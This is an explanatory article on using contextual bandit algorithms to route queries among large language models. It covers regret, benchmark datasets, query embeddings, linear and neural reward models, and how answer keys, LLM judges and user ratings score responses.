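# Contextual bandits for choosing among large language models

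## What a model router does and why it is a bandit problem

A model router is a program that decides which of several large language models will answer a query, before any of them starts to answer. Language models vary in size and price, and a service that builds on them can usually reach dozens. OpenAI built a router into GPT-5, Microsoft sells one through its Azure cloud, and a company called Not Diamond offers one that covers more than sixty models. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested these three commercial routers alongside nine open-source ones.

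The simplest reason to use several models is price. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) ran three models on the same benchmark questions and had a fourth model grade every answer from 0 to 1. On the 1,824 questions kept for testing, Llama-3.1-8B cost about 3 cents per thousand queries and averaged 0.793. Mistral-Large cost 53 cents and averaged 0.923. Gemini-2.5-Pro cost about 15 dollars, about 530 times as much as Llama, and averaged 0.932. Moving from Mistral to Gemini multiplied the cost by 28 and raised the average grade by less than 0.01.

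The other reason is that the model with the best average is not the best on every query. An oracle, an imaginary router that knows the best model for each query, would have averaged 0.963 on the same questions. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern among eleven older models. GPT-4 led on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, but Yi-34B narrowly beat it at choosing the right ending for a sentence (0.931 against 0.923), at a twelfth of the cost. Claude 2 scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on school arithmetic. On MMLU, the oracle scored 0.957 against GPT-4's 0.828, at 7% of the cost.

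Oracle scores like these overstate the possible gains from routing, though. On Winogrande, a test with two possible answers per question, the oracle scored 1.0 while the best single model scored 0.858. But if eleven models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 99.95% of the time, and no router could predict which one.

### One round of routing

A router in service repeats the same short cycle for every query:

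1. A query arrives as text.
2. An encoder turns the text into a vector of numbers, the *context*. Normally this is an *embedding*, a vector computed so that texts of similar meaning get nearby vectors.
3. The router applies its current rule to the context and picks one *arm*, the general term for an option it can choose. Here each arm is a language model.
4. The chosen model answers, and the service pays for that one call.
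5. A score for the answer comes back, the *reward*, and the router uses it to revise its estimates before a later query.

Routing adds little delay. Taberner-Miller's router takes 9.8 milliseconds, including the embedding, while a typical model call takes about a second. A user's rating may arrive hours later, so the system stores each context and can still use the rating when it comes.

The term "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit," a name for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines learns only what the machine just played has paid out. In a *contextual* bandit problem, the gambler also gets a clue before each play, which for a router is the query, and the best machine depends on that clue.

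A *policy* is the rule that assigns a model to each context, or a probability to each model. The reward is the number the router receives after a response, usually a quality score between 0 and 1 and sometimes less a charge for cost. Write $x_t$ for the context in round $t$ and $r_{t,a}$ for the reward that model $a$ would earn there. Write $V(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect over $T$ rounds. The objective is the policy that makes this total largest:

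$$V(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[r_{t,\pi(x_t)}\big],\qquad \pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi)$$

*Regret* is the reward lost by comparison with always choosing the best model. The routing literature took over the definition of Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*:

$$R(T)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t^{*}}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\right]$$

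Here $a_t$ is the model the router chose and $a_t^{*}$ is the model with the highest *expected* reward for that context. If the best model would earn 0.9 on average for such a query and the chosen one 0.7, the round adds 0.2 to the regret. Because regret compares expected rewards, a weak model's lucky guess does not count against the router. It does count when the router is compared with an oracle that picks the winner for each query from recorded scores.

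### What bandit feedback leaves out

Suppose a service has two models and receives 1,000 queries. The scores below are invented.

| Query | Small model's score | Large model's score | What a bandit router receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9, from the small model |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3, from the small model |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7, from the large model |
| … | … | … | … |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9, from the large model |
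| Scores in all | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A supervised router learns from *full-information feedback*, so it needs both middle columns, 2,000 scored answers. A router in service gets *bandit feedback*, a reward for the chosen model only. After query 2 it has received a poor score of 0.3, but not the 0.8 that the large model would have earned. It cannot compute its own regret because that requires the missing scores, which only a researcher with the complete table has.

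The router's choices also determine which scores are missing. If the large model happens to do badly on its first few queries and the router stops calling it, no later score can correct the mistake. The router therefore needs *exploration*, choosing a model partly to learn how good it is, as well as *exploitation*, choosing the model that looks best on present estimates. The scores it does collect are also a biased sample. A router that sends its hardest queries to the large model may record a lower average for that model than for the small one, even if the large model is better on every query.

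With more models, the router sees a smaller share of the scores, only one in eleven when there are eleven models. Taberner-Miller points out that calling every model on every prompt would multiply the cost of the service by the number of models. That cost is bearable for a one-off study. *LLMRouterBench* (January 2026), a dataset covering nearly 24,000 prompts, reports 2,772 dollars in fees for about 161,500 answers from thirteen leading models, or under two cents per answer, plus 1,000 hours of computing for twenty small models. Scoring every model on every prompt becomes a burden when a service must repeat it for each new model and each shift in what its users ask.

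### Four related methods

Most routers learn offline from full information. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, object that a router in service sees only the chosen model's result. Offline training can still work well. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *CARROT*, estimate for every model the chance that it will answer a query correctly and the price of its answer, then pick the model with the best weighted combination. On Hu and colleagues' data, this came close to GPT-4's accuracy at half its cost. A bandit router can make predictions of the same form, but it learns from the results of the models it chooses and keeps learning in service. An offline router keeps its old estimates after a provider alters a model, until someone collects complete scores again and retrains it.

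A cascade calls a cheap model first, has a judge score the reply, and moves to a more expensive model if the score falls below a threshold. FrugalGPT, from 2023, is the best-known example. When prices differ as widely as Taberner-Miller's, a wasted first call to Llama adds only 3 cents to a 15-dollar bill. However, the user waits longer, and the method depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, cascades beat every individual model by a wide margin when the judge's error rate was at most 0.1, but their advantage could collapse quickly once the rate passed 0.2. A cascade also needs the judge's verdict while the user waits, whereas a bandit router can use a verdict that arrives the next day.

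An A/B test splits traffic at random between two models, compares their average scores and sends all later traffic to the winner. A bandit without context differs only in shifting traffic towards the better model while the test is still running. Both methods ignore the query. On Taberner-Miller's questions, either method, judged on quality alone, would settle on Gemini, which scores 0.932, and could not reach 0.963.

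A router may gain less from reading the query than that distance suggests. Hu and colleagues compared two offline routers that read the query with a baseline that ignores it and picks models at random, in the best proportions for a given budget. The routers did better on MMLU and Winogrande, about equally well on two other tasks, and worse on two more. Both routers were simple, but they learned from complete scores, and a bandit router would have had fewer scores from the same data. The case for a bandit router therefore depends on whether different queries favor different models and whether the context captures those differences.

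Full reinforcement learning covers problems in which a choice changes the situation that the learner faces next, as a move in chess does. The bandit formulation assumes that the choice of model does not affect which query comes next. This is reasonable for unrelated requests but a simplification for a long conversation, where a bad answer may provoke a follow-up question that a good one would have made unnecessary. A fixed budget also links the rounds, because money spent on one query is not available for later ones. Wei and colleagues train their router with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, but each of their training episodes lasts a single round, so it is still a bandit problem.

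*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes routing, which selects one model per query, from cascades and from ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models.

### From news articles to language models

The formulation came to model routing from news recommendation. Li and colleagues, most of them at Yahoo, had to choose which article to show each visitor to the company's front page. Articles were the arms, features of the visitor and the article formed the context, and a click earned a reward of 1. They could not observe whether the visitor would have clicked on an article that the page did not show. Their algorithm, LinUCB, fits a linear reward model and adds a bonus for uncertainty. In a test on more than 33 million recorded events, it drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit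 without context. Many model routers still use LinUCB as a starting point.

In August 2025, Panda, Magazine and colleagues made the parallel explicit in *Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints*, with a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down in place of the click. Others had already studied routing among language models in an online bandit setting, although Panda and colleagues describe their work as the first, to the best of their knowledge. Wei and colleagues list a bandit-style method from 2024, C2MAB-V, and two more systems, LLM Bandit and MixLLM, appeared in February 2025.

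Choosing a model differs from choosing which article to show on a website in both cost and feedback. Every article costs the website the same to show, but one model can cost hundreds of times as much as another. The website can also record clicks automatically, whereas a person or an automated system has to judge whether a model's answer was good.

### The recorded datasets

Nearly all experiments on bandit routing use *replay*, in which the researcher looks up recorded answers and scores instead of calling the models, and shows the router only the score of the model it chose. Four collections of these records appear repeatedly in the experiments.

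| Dataset | Released | Queries | Models | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | November 2023 | about 183,000 | seven answers per query, from a pool that includes GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 | GPT-4 ranked the answers |
| RouterBench | March 2024 | 36,497 with complete scores | 11, up to GPT-4 and Claude 2 | mostly exact match; GPT-4 as judge for the rest |
| SPROUT | February 2025 | 44,241 | 13, up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | a Llama model compared each answer with a reference |
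| RouterArena | October 2025 | 8,400 | each router brings its own pool | share of correct answers, with cost and other measures |

RouterBench, the most widely used routing benchmark, contains 405,467 recorded answers by Hu and colleagues' count. Tsai and Tran (2026), in *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB*, use 36,497 queries and eleven models, which makes 401,467 answers. A further 800 queries from a search company, which Hu and colleagues evaluated with five models, would account exactly for the other 4,000. Most of the benchmark's tasks are exam questions, with MMLU supplying 57 of the 64 according to *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026).

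All of RouterBench's models are from the GPT-4 generation or earlier. The strongest is a GPT-4 version from November 2023, and the rest include GPT-3.5, the first two Claude generations, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A service choosing models in late 2026 would have little reason to use any of them. Researchers can still use the dataset to test whether one algorithm learns faster than another from the same scores. But the savings measured on it depend on those models' prices and weaknesses, and may be larger or smaller with current models.

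Somerstep and colleagues built SPROUT partly to fix such faults. It has newer models, prompts without worked examples, a large share of questions that imitate real user requests, and token counts for every answer, so researchers can recompute costs when prices change. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. The models' output prices range from 6 cents to 15 dollars per million tokens, but the models date from 2024.

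RouterArena, by contrast, is a shared benchmark for finished routers. Lu and colleagues drew its queries from 44 subject categories and ran 42 models on each query to measure its difficulty. They classed a query as hard if at most four models answered it correctly, and as easy if at least 20 did. Most of the routers they tested exceeded 89% accuracy on the easy queries, and many fell below 10% on the hard ones. The routers' most common mistake was calling an expensive model when a cheap one would have answered correctly.

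## Contexts and arms: how queries and models are represented

A router can send easy queries to a cheap model only if their contexts differ from those of hard queries. How it represents the models also affects what it learns from each score. If it keeps a separate record for each model, it can't use one model's score to learn about the others.

### From text to numbers

The encoder in a bandit router is usually a small pretrained neural network. A common choice is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which produces an embedding of 384 numbers. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that joins this embedding to 40 hand-designed features for the request's length, signs of the task type, formatting and hints about the budget, giving a context of 424 numbers. The router ranked second on RouterArena's public leaderboard in May 2026.

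Taberner-Miller uses the same encoder but reduces its output to 26 numbers. The reduction uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Taberner-Miller found these directions from about 46,000 prompts sent to LMSYS Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The router keeps a query's position along the top 25 directions, rescales these positions so that each varies equally, and adds a constant 1.

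The smaller context saves memory and time. LinUCB stores a square matrix for each model, with one row and one column for each number in the context, so 26 numbers take 676 entries and 424 take 179,776. In a speed test with three models, choosing a model and learning from its score took 43 microseconds with 26 numbers and about 620 with 385 (the full embedding plus a constant). Users would not notice the difference, because computing the embedding takes far longer than either.

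The greater benefit is that a router with fewer parameters needs fewer scores to estimate them. Taberner-Miller fitted starting estimates on 1,680 randomly chosen prompts and again on all 8,373 training prompts, and the median regret on the test questions was almost the same (55.1 and 55.5). For a model with 26 parameters, 1,680 prompts is about 65 per parameter, while for one with 424 it would be about four.

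Principal component analysis loses information. It keeps the directions in which prompts differ most, and these may not be the directions in which the models' scores differ. An easy algebra problem and a hard one may look almost alike after the reduction, and feedback cannot restore the lost information. The speed test used random vectors instead of prompts, so it could not measure this loss.

A larger encoder does not necessarily improve routing. Tsai and Tran compared four encoders in the same router, and the small MiniLM was one of the two best, while multilingual-e5-large-instruct was the worst. Panda and colleagues found that their router still outperformed other bandit algorithms when they replaced OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small with another encoder, Instructor-XL. Routing took 0.239 seconds with the OpenAI embedding and 0.065 seconds with Instructor-XL, while GPT-4 took 2.5 seconds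 to answer. *MixLLM* enriches the context in another way, by attaching tags to the query.

### One parameter vector per model

The simplest way to get from a context to a choice is a linear reward model:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t,a}\mid x_t]=x_t\cdot\theta_a$$

Here $\theta_a$ is a list of weights for model $a$, one for each number in the context. The router multiplies each context number by its weight and adds the results.

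In an invented example, the context has one feature, which is high for mathematical queries, and a constant 1. The small model has weights (−0.10, 0.80) and the large model has weights (−0.02, 0.90). For a mathematical query with context (2, 1), the formula predicts 0.60 for the small model and 0.86 for the large one. For a casual query with context (−1.5, 1), it predicts 0.95 for the small model and 0.93 for the large one, so the small model is the better choice even before the router considers its price. The constant's weight sets a model's baseline prediction, and the other weights adjust it to the query.

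The router estimates the weights by ridge regression, which fits a line to past rewards while pulling uncertain weights towards zero:

$$\hat\theta_a=A_a^{-1}b_a,\qquad A_a=\lambda I+\sum_{\tau:\,a_\tau=a}x_\tau x_\tau^{\top},\qquad b_a=\sum_{\tau:\,a_\tau=a}r_\tau x_\tau$$

Both sums run over the rounds in which the router chose model $a$. The table $A_a$ records what kinds of queries the model has answered, $b_a$ records how well it did on them, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the estimated weights are pulled towards zero. After each reward the router adds one term to each sum, so it need not store old queries.

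Both routers keep a separate record of this kind for each model. Taberner-Miller's router, with three models and 26 numbers, has 78 weights to learn. Bao and colleagues' router, with ten models and 424 numbers, has 4,240. A score for one model changes only that model's weights, even if another model from the same developer would probably have done equally well.

The Yahoo team's 2010 article on LinUCB already offered a remedy, a *hybrid* model that adds a term common to all arms:

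$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t,a}\mid x_t]=z_{t,a}\cdot\beta+x_t\cdot\theta_a$$

The vector $z_{t,a}$ describes the combination of context and arm, and rewards from every arm help to estimate $\beta$. For a router, $z_{t,a}$ could include model features such as size or developer.

### A shared space for queries and models

Panda and colleagues place queries and models in one space, so that a query lies close to the models that suit it. Their router, PILOT, first passes the query's embedding $\phi(q)$ through a learned linear map, $\psi(q)=W\phi(q)+b$. Every model has a vector $\theta_a$ in the same space, and the expected reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

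$$\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid a,q_t]=\cos\big(\psi(q_t),\theta_a\big)$$

Panda and colleagues learn the map and the initial model vectors from recorded human preferences before the router goes into service. After that, the map stays fixed, and the router updates each model's vector by ridge regression with that model's own $A_a$ and $b_a$. PILOT is then a set of separate linear models again, but they share the map. The map replaces a general-purpose embedding with one shaped by people's preferences among models, whereas principal component analysis reduces the embedding without any information about the models.

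One drawback of the cosine is that it ignores the length of a model's vector. If one model's rewards were always half of another's, ridge regression would eventually give the two vectors the same direction but different lengths, and the cosine formula would rate the models equally. A plain dot product, as in the linear model above, keeps the difference.

### A non-linear alternative

A linear model cannot represent an effect that appears only when features occur together. If an LLM writes good French and good code but fails on programming questions asked in French, no weights for "French" and "code" will capture the failure. NeuralUCB, a bandit algorithm that replaces the linear formula with a neural network, can in principle learn such effects.

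Tsai and Tran applied it to routing in March 2026. Their network receives the query's embedding, some auxiliary features, a label for the query's subject domain and a learned vector for the candidate model. From these it predicts the reward, the quality score scaled down according to cost. The network's last hidden layer is the context for a LinUCB-style uncertainty bonus. All eleven models share one uncertainty table, so a score for one model also reduces the router's uncertainty about similar cases with other models. A second branch of the network predicts whether exploration is worthwhile for the query. If not, the router takes the model with the highest predicted reward.

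Tsai and Tran divided RouterBench into 20 slices of about 1,800 queries and retrained the network after each slice. NeuralUCB's average reward stayed between about 0.59 and 0.61. Always calling the cheapest model earned 0.51 to 0.53, and random choice earned 0.31 to 0.33. RouteLLM-BERT, an offline router that chooses between two models, earned 0.35 to 0.36, but its two models were those with the highest and lowest average reward. NeuralUCB spent about a third as much as a reference policy that always maximizes quality, but its quality was noticeably lower.

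These results do not show that the neural network is worth its complexity. Tsai and Tran did not run LinUCB or a policy that always calls the model with the best average reward on the same data. The stable average also suggests that the router gained little from feedback after the first slice. The domain labels come with the benchmark, whereas a service would have to infer them from the query.

### What the context contributes

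To test their context, Bao and colleagues replaced its 424 numbers with a constant, and their router then sent every query to DeepSeek-chat. They conclude that the embedding carries information about individual queries. This result alone cannot show that, because any bandit without context settles on a single model.

The scores are better evidence of how much reading the query helps. Always calling DeepSeek-chat scores 70.31 on the Arena score, RouterArena's 100-point measure, which weights accuracy ten times as heavily as cost. The submitted router, trained on other data, scored 72.08, and an oracle that picked the best model for each query would have scored 80.72. Reading the query closed about a sixth of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. Accuracy rose from 70.27% to 75.54%, while the cost per thousand queries rose from 10 cents to a dollar. Bao and colleagues also fitted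 a version to complete scores on RouterArena's own queries, and it reached 74.05 when tested on those same queries.

Taberner-Miller's 26-number context helped even less when judged on quality alone. With no budget limit and a warm start, the router averaged 0.933 on the test questions, 0.001 above Gemini alone and 0.030 below the oracle. Either the context leaves out what distinguishes the models, or much of the oracle's lead is due to chance.

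Two wordings of the same request should normally go to the same model. In Bao and colleagues' test, the router chose a different model for the paraphrase in 16.7% of pairs. They attribute this largely to frequent near-ties, in which a small shift in the embedding can reverse the order of the top two models' predicted rewards. They then had the router pick the model with the higher average reward on the training data whenever the top two predictions were within 0.02 of each other. This reduced the share of changed choices to 2.4% but lowered the Arena score by about 0.86 points.

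Switching models does little harm if both are equally good for the query. But the rule, which ignores the query in close cases, removed nearly half of the router's 1.77-point lead over always calling DeepSeek-chat. The small differences in prediction therefore contained some useful information, even though rewording the query could reverse them. A service that values consistent behavior may still prefer the rule. Bao and colleagues also report a score of only 22.62 on RouterArena's robustness measure, and they do not explain how this fits with the router choosing the same model in 83.3% of pairs.

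### What counts as an arm

Many current models can answer directly or reason at length first. According to *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for switching between such modes, Qwen3.5 can think, answer without thinking, or think within a token budget, while gpt-oss has low, medium and high settings. A bandit treats one model at two settings as two arms, because the settings produce different answers at different costs. Bao and colleagues likewise list DeepSeek-chat and DeepSeek-reasoner separately in their pool.

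*Route to Reason* (2025) builds a router on this principle. It predicts the performance and token count of every pair of model and reasoning strategy, enters the predictions in a table and picks the best pair for the query. The router improved accuracy while using over 60% fewer tokens than the best single model.

The drawback is the number of arms. Ten language models at three settings make 30 arms, and with a 424-number context, a separate linear model for each arm would require 12,720 weights in total. Most of these weights would be redundant, since a language model that has little legal knowledge at its low setting probably has little at its high setting. A hybrid model could reduce the total by using one set of weights for each language model and another for each setting.

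A token budget adds a further difficulty because it can take any value, so there is no finite list of arms. *DART* (2026) avoids this by calculating the budget from draft answers that the model writes without extended reasoning. If the drafts agree, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise it lets the model reason, with a larger budget the more the drafts differ. This is not routing in the strict sense, since the decision comes after the model has started to answer. But disagreement among drafts is more direct evidence of how hard the query is for that model than an embedding of the query.

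### Describing models by their features

If the router learns a separate weight vector for each arm, it starts with no useful estimates for a new model. It can predict rewards for a model it has never chosen if it instead learns how rewards depend on the models' features.

*LLM Bandit* (Li, 2025) represents each model with an *identity vector* of 128 numbers. The method adapts item response theory, which testing experts use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty from test answers. A neural network takes a prompt's embedding and a model's identity vector and predicts whether the model will handle the prompt well. Li trains the network and the vectors together on recorded scores and comparisons covering well over a hundred models.

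A second network computes a vector $h$ from the query, the costs and identity vectors of the available models, and the user's preference between quality and cost. The router then chooses model $k$ with a probability that grows with the dot product of the two vectors:

$$\pi(k\mid x)\propto\exp(I_k\cdot h)$$

Because $h$ has the same length as an identity vector, the formula works for any set of models. To add a model, Li has it answer a few dozen prompts, grades the answers and fits only its identity vector, leaving both networks unchanged. The prompts range from ones whose scores the first network predicts well to ones whose scores it predicts badly.

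Li tested this on two Aya models from Cohere and six sizes of Qwen2.5, none of which had appeared in training. With 10, 20 or 50 graded prompts per model, the router did about as well as one trained specifically on the new models. With 50 prompts, it nearly matched the results from identity vectors fitted on the full benchmark.

The test was favorable in two ways. The graded prompts came from the same benchmark as the test queries, so the test does not show how well a vector fitted on exam questions would work for a company whose customers ask other kinds of questions. The training data also included Qwen2, the predecessor of Qwen2.5, and several Cohere models. Despite its title, *LLM Bandit* trains its router offline from complete scores, and Li leaves learning from live feedback to future work.

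A model can also be described by its results on a set of representative prompts. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to route queries among more than 30 models that were new to the router. *Cost-Aware Contrastive Routing for LLMs* (Shirkavand, Gao and colleagues) instead computes a compact "footprint" from the raw scores that an open model assigns to possible next tokens. For models available only through a provider's interface, it uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Such features still require a few calls to the new model, but far fewer than scoring it on a whole benchmark.

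## Reward: how the quality of a response is scored

A router fits its weights to the scores it receives, so flaws in the scoring affect which models it chooses. Experiments and live services get their scores from five main sources.

| Source of the score | What it measures | Who bears the cost | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key or software test | whether the answer is correct | whoever writes the key or the test | at once |
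| LLM judge | how well the answer meets a written rubric | the service, for a second model call | seconds later |
| Thumbs up or down | whether a user who chose to click approved | the user, one click | seconds to days later, or never |
| Comparison of two answers | which answer the user liked better | the service, for a second answer, and the user, who reads both | after the user has read both |
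| Repeated query | whether the user was unhappy enough to ask again | the user, and the service, which has to answer again | when the user returns |

### Answer keys and software tests

With an answer key, a program compares the response with a stored correct answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the response against a set of tests. Once someone has written the key, scoring another response takes almost no work, and the score doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

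A live service seldom has an answer key, because people mostly ask questions whose answers they do not know. Some tasks offer a substitute. A coding assistant can run the customer's own tests, and an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, can be scored on whether it completes the task. These results can take a while. The router in *ORACLE* (2026), which assigns tasks to agents, gets a reward only when a task ends. It therefore maintains a single set of estimates and keeps routing new tasks while earlier ones are still running.

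Right-or-wrong scores also reward lucky guesses, which inflate an oracle's lead. Zou, Zeng and Zuo (2026) encountered this problem in *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* when they tested a router on four models and four sets of questions. Even a router that always picks the most accurate model for the task can accumulate regret against the oracle at a steady rate, so their main measure was regret against each task's most accurate model. This regret falls by one point whenever the router's chosen model correctly answers a question that the task's best model missed.

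### A language model as judge

An LLM judge can score an answer to almost any question. Taberner-Miller used DeepSeek-R1, which scored every response from 0 to 1 on reasoning quality (weighted 0.4), instruction following (0.3) and communication quality (0.3). The rubric defines each range of scores. For example, a reasoning score of 0.7 to 0.8 means the argument is sound apart from a trivial error that doesn't change the conclusion.

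The rubric allows up to 0.2 for reasoning even when a response takes a completely wrong approach. If that response also gets full marks for following instructions and for writing quality, these weights give it a total of 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.68, where an answer key would give 0. The judge also had to assess correctness without an answer key, because its prompt contained only the question and the response, although Taberner-Miller's questions came from public benchmarks, most of which have answer keys.

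The service pays for every judgment. The rubric alone is about 300 words, so scoring answers from Llama-3.1-8B almost certainly costs more than producing them, which costs 3 cents per thousand. A service can save money by scoring only some of its answers. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this situation.

To test whether the results depended on the judge, Taberner-Miller had GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score the same three models' recorded answers to 2,000 of the questions. None of the judges came from a company whose model was being graded, which removes one possible source of favoritism. All three judges ranked Gemini first, Mistral second and Llama third by average score.

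Taberner-Miller then took the model that R1 had scored highest on each question and looked up the other two judges' scores for its answer. Under each of those judges, these picks earned at least 97.4% of what the best possible choices would have earned. The averages for Gemini alone make this weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

| Judge | Gemini on every question | Best model for each question, by this judge's scores | Possible gain from choosing per question | R1's picks, scored by this judge |
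|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.935 | 0.966 | 0.031 | 0.966 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.964 | 0.979 | 0.016 | 0.955 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.928 | 0.948 | 0.020 | 0.923 |

R1's picks scored lower than Gemini alone under both of the other judges, and the other judges' picks also did when a different judge scored them. A score of 97% is easy to reach when the scores are this close together. By GPT-4.1-mini's scores, calling Mistral every time would also have earned 97% of the maximum.

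Much of the apparent gain from choosing per question is therefore specific to one judge. Two judges' scores for the same response differed by about 0.075 on average, while Gemini's average lead over Mistral was about 0.012 under all three judges. With that much noise, a model can get the highest of three scores through scoring error as well as through a better answer. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude each agreed with R1 on the best model for only about half of the questions, compared with about a third for random choice. Even on questions where R1's scores for the models differed by 0.30 or more, the two judges each agreed with R1 only 56% to 58% of the time. The judges' full rankings agreed much better on those questions, which suggests that they could identify a bad answer more reliably than the best one.

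Taberner-Miller kept R1 as the only judge in the main experiments partly because its scores separated the models most widely. Wide gaps make learning easier in a simulation, but noise also widens them. Averaging the three judges' scores shrank the average gap between models by 30% and reduced the share of questions with a gap of at least 0.05 from 31% to 17%.

By these figures, a service that considers only quality would gain little from routing among these three models. A perfect choice for every question would add 0.031 to Gemini's average under R1 and 0.016 to 0.020 under the other judges, and no router can choose perfectly. Taberner-Miller also reran the router under each judge, without a warm start or a budget limit, and it cut regret by 52% to 61% compared with random choice. But random choice is a weak baseline because it sends a third of the questions to Llama. Based on the possible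 gains above, always calling Gemini would have had a regret of about 41 under R1 over the 1,328 test questions, compared with 51 for the router. The router also did worse than Gemini under the other two judges. It is more useful if it can find the questions on which a much cheaper model does about as well.

None of this establishes that the judges' scores match what people want. Taberner-Miller leaves the comparison with human preferences to future work.

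A router can use predicted rewards in place of a judge's scores. In the router that Sridhar and colleagues propose, the chosen model gets its real reward, and related models get "surrogate" rewards from a predictor trained on earlier data. A graph that depends on the query determines which models are related. One call can thus update the estimates for several models, and weights control how much each surrogate counts. The method assumes a limit on the predictor's bias or variance. Random errors in the predictions would average out over many queries, but more queries will not correct a predictor that always overrates one model.

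### Thumbs up or down

A thumbs rating costs the service nothing and comes from the person who needed the answer, but many users don't bother to rate. Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback*, add that users may be unable to put a number on their satisfaction, especially for open-ended questions, or to check whether an answer is correct. A thumbs rating is easier to give than a score out of ten, but users still may not know whether the answer is correct.

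Users who rate responses are not a random sample. Suppose that a small model and a large model each answer 1,000 queries, and that the small model satisfies 800 users and the large one 900. If 5% of satisfied users click thumbs up and 20% of dissatisfied users click thumbs down, the small model gets 40 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down, while the large model gets 45 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down.

| Model | Satisfied users | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Approval among raters |
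|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 800 of 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Large | 900 of 1,000 | 45 | 20 | 69% |

The router ranks the models correctly, but it estimates the difference between them at 19 points when it is really 10. That matters if it has to decide whether the large model is worth its price. The ranking can also be wrong. If the large model makes people wait a minute, its dissatisfied users may be more likely to complain. If half of them clicked thumbs down, the large model would have 45 ratings up and 50 down, an approval of 47%, and the router would rank the small model higher. The service cannot correct for this from the clicks alone, because they don't show how many of the silent users were satisfied.

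Ratings also arrive late. If a service handles 1,000 queries an hour and ratings take an hour, the router makes its first 1,000 choices without any feedback. According to earlier theory cited in *ORACLE*, such a delay adds to a bandit's total regret but does not multiply it, so the loss matters less as traffic accumulates. Delay can also cause problems for a router that returns to models it has not tried recently, because it can mistake a model whose ratings have not yet arrived for one of these. Taberner-Miller's router avoids this by counting the time since it last called a model or received a score for it, whichever is more recent. In the experiments, however, every score arrived immediately. Taberner-Miller lists variable delays and ratings for only a fraction of requests among the conditions still to be tested.

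### Comparing two answers

Many people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one. In a *dueling bandit*, the router picks two models for each query, the user chooses between their answers, and the router learns only which answer the user chose. Chiang and colleagues built their router on this kind of feedback.

To learn from such choices, the router needs a rule that connects them to the rewards it cannot observe. Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If $r^*(x,a)$ is the hidden reward of model $a$ on query $x$, the probability that the user prefers $a$ to $b$ is

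$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(r^*(x,b)-r^*(x,a)\big)}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the probability that $a$ is preferred is 50%. It rises to 88% if $a$'s reward is higher by 2, but only to 52.5% if it is higher by 0.1. If quality is scored from 0 to 1 and not rescaled, one comparison between two good models is hardly more informative than a coin toss, so the router needs many comparisons.

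The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the result. A user who finds both answers useless still picks a winner, so the router can learn which model is better but not whether either is good enough.

Regret in this setting is the average of what the two chosen models, $i_t$ and $j_t$, lose to the best model:

$$R(T)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\big(r^*(x_t,a_t^*)-r^*(x_t,i_t)\big)+\big(r^*(x_t,a_t^*)-r^*(x_t,j_t)\big)\Big]$$

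A round adds no regret only if both chosen models are as good as the best one. When the router picks the same model for both responses, comparing them gives no information about which model is better.

The formula leaves out the price of the second answer. At Taberner-Miller's prices, a thousand queries cost $0.53 with Mistral alone and about $15.50 when Mistral and Gemini both answer. A service that uses routing to save money could afford such comparisons on only a small share of its traffic. The user also has to wait for two answers and read both.

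Chiang and colleagues tested their router on RouterBench and on MixInstruct, a collection of 110,000 instructions that eleven open models answered. They first fine-tuned the encoder that embeds queries so that queries from the same category lay closer together. For RouterBench, this took only five sample queries from each of seven benchmarks. To represent each model, they then averaged the embeddings of a few sample queries from each category and combined these averages according to how well the model did in each category.

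The choice of encoder strongly affected the router's regret. In a preliminary simulation with five exam subjects, the router used model descriptions built with OpenAI's large general-purpose embedding, and its regret grew at an almost constant rate, which means it was learning very little. On RouterBench, small fine-tuned encoders achieved lower regret than both their original versions and the OpenAI embedding. Giving a model credit only for categories in which it ranked among the top three worked better than counting all categories. The fine-tuned encoders still had lower regret when a benchmark new to the router was introduced partway through the run.

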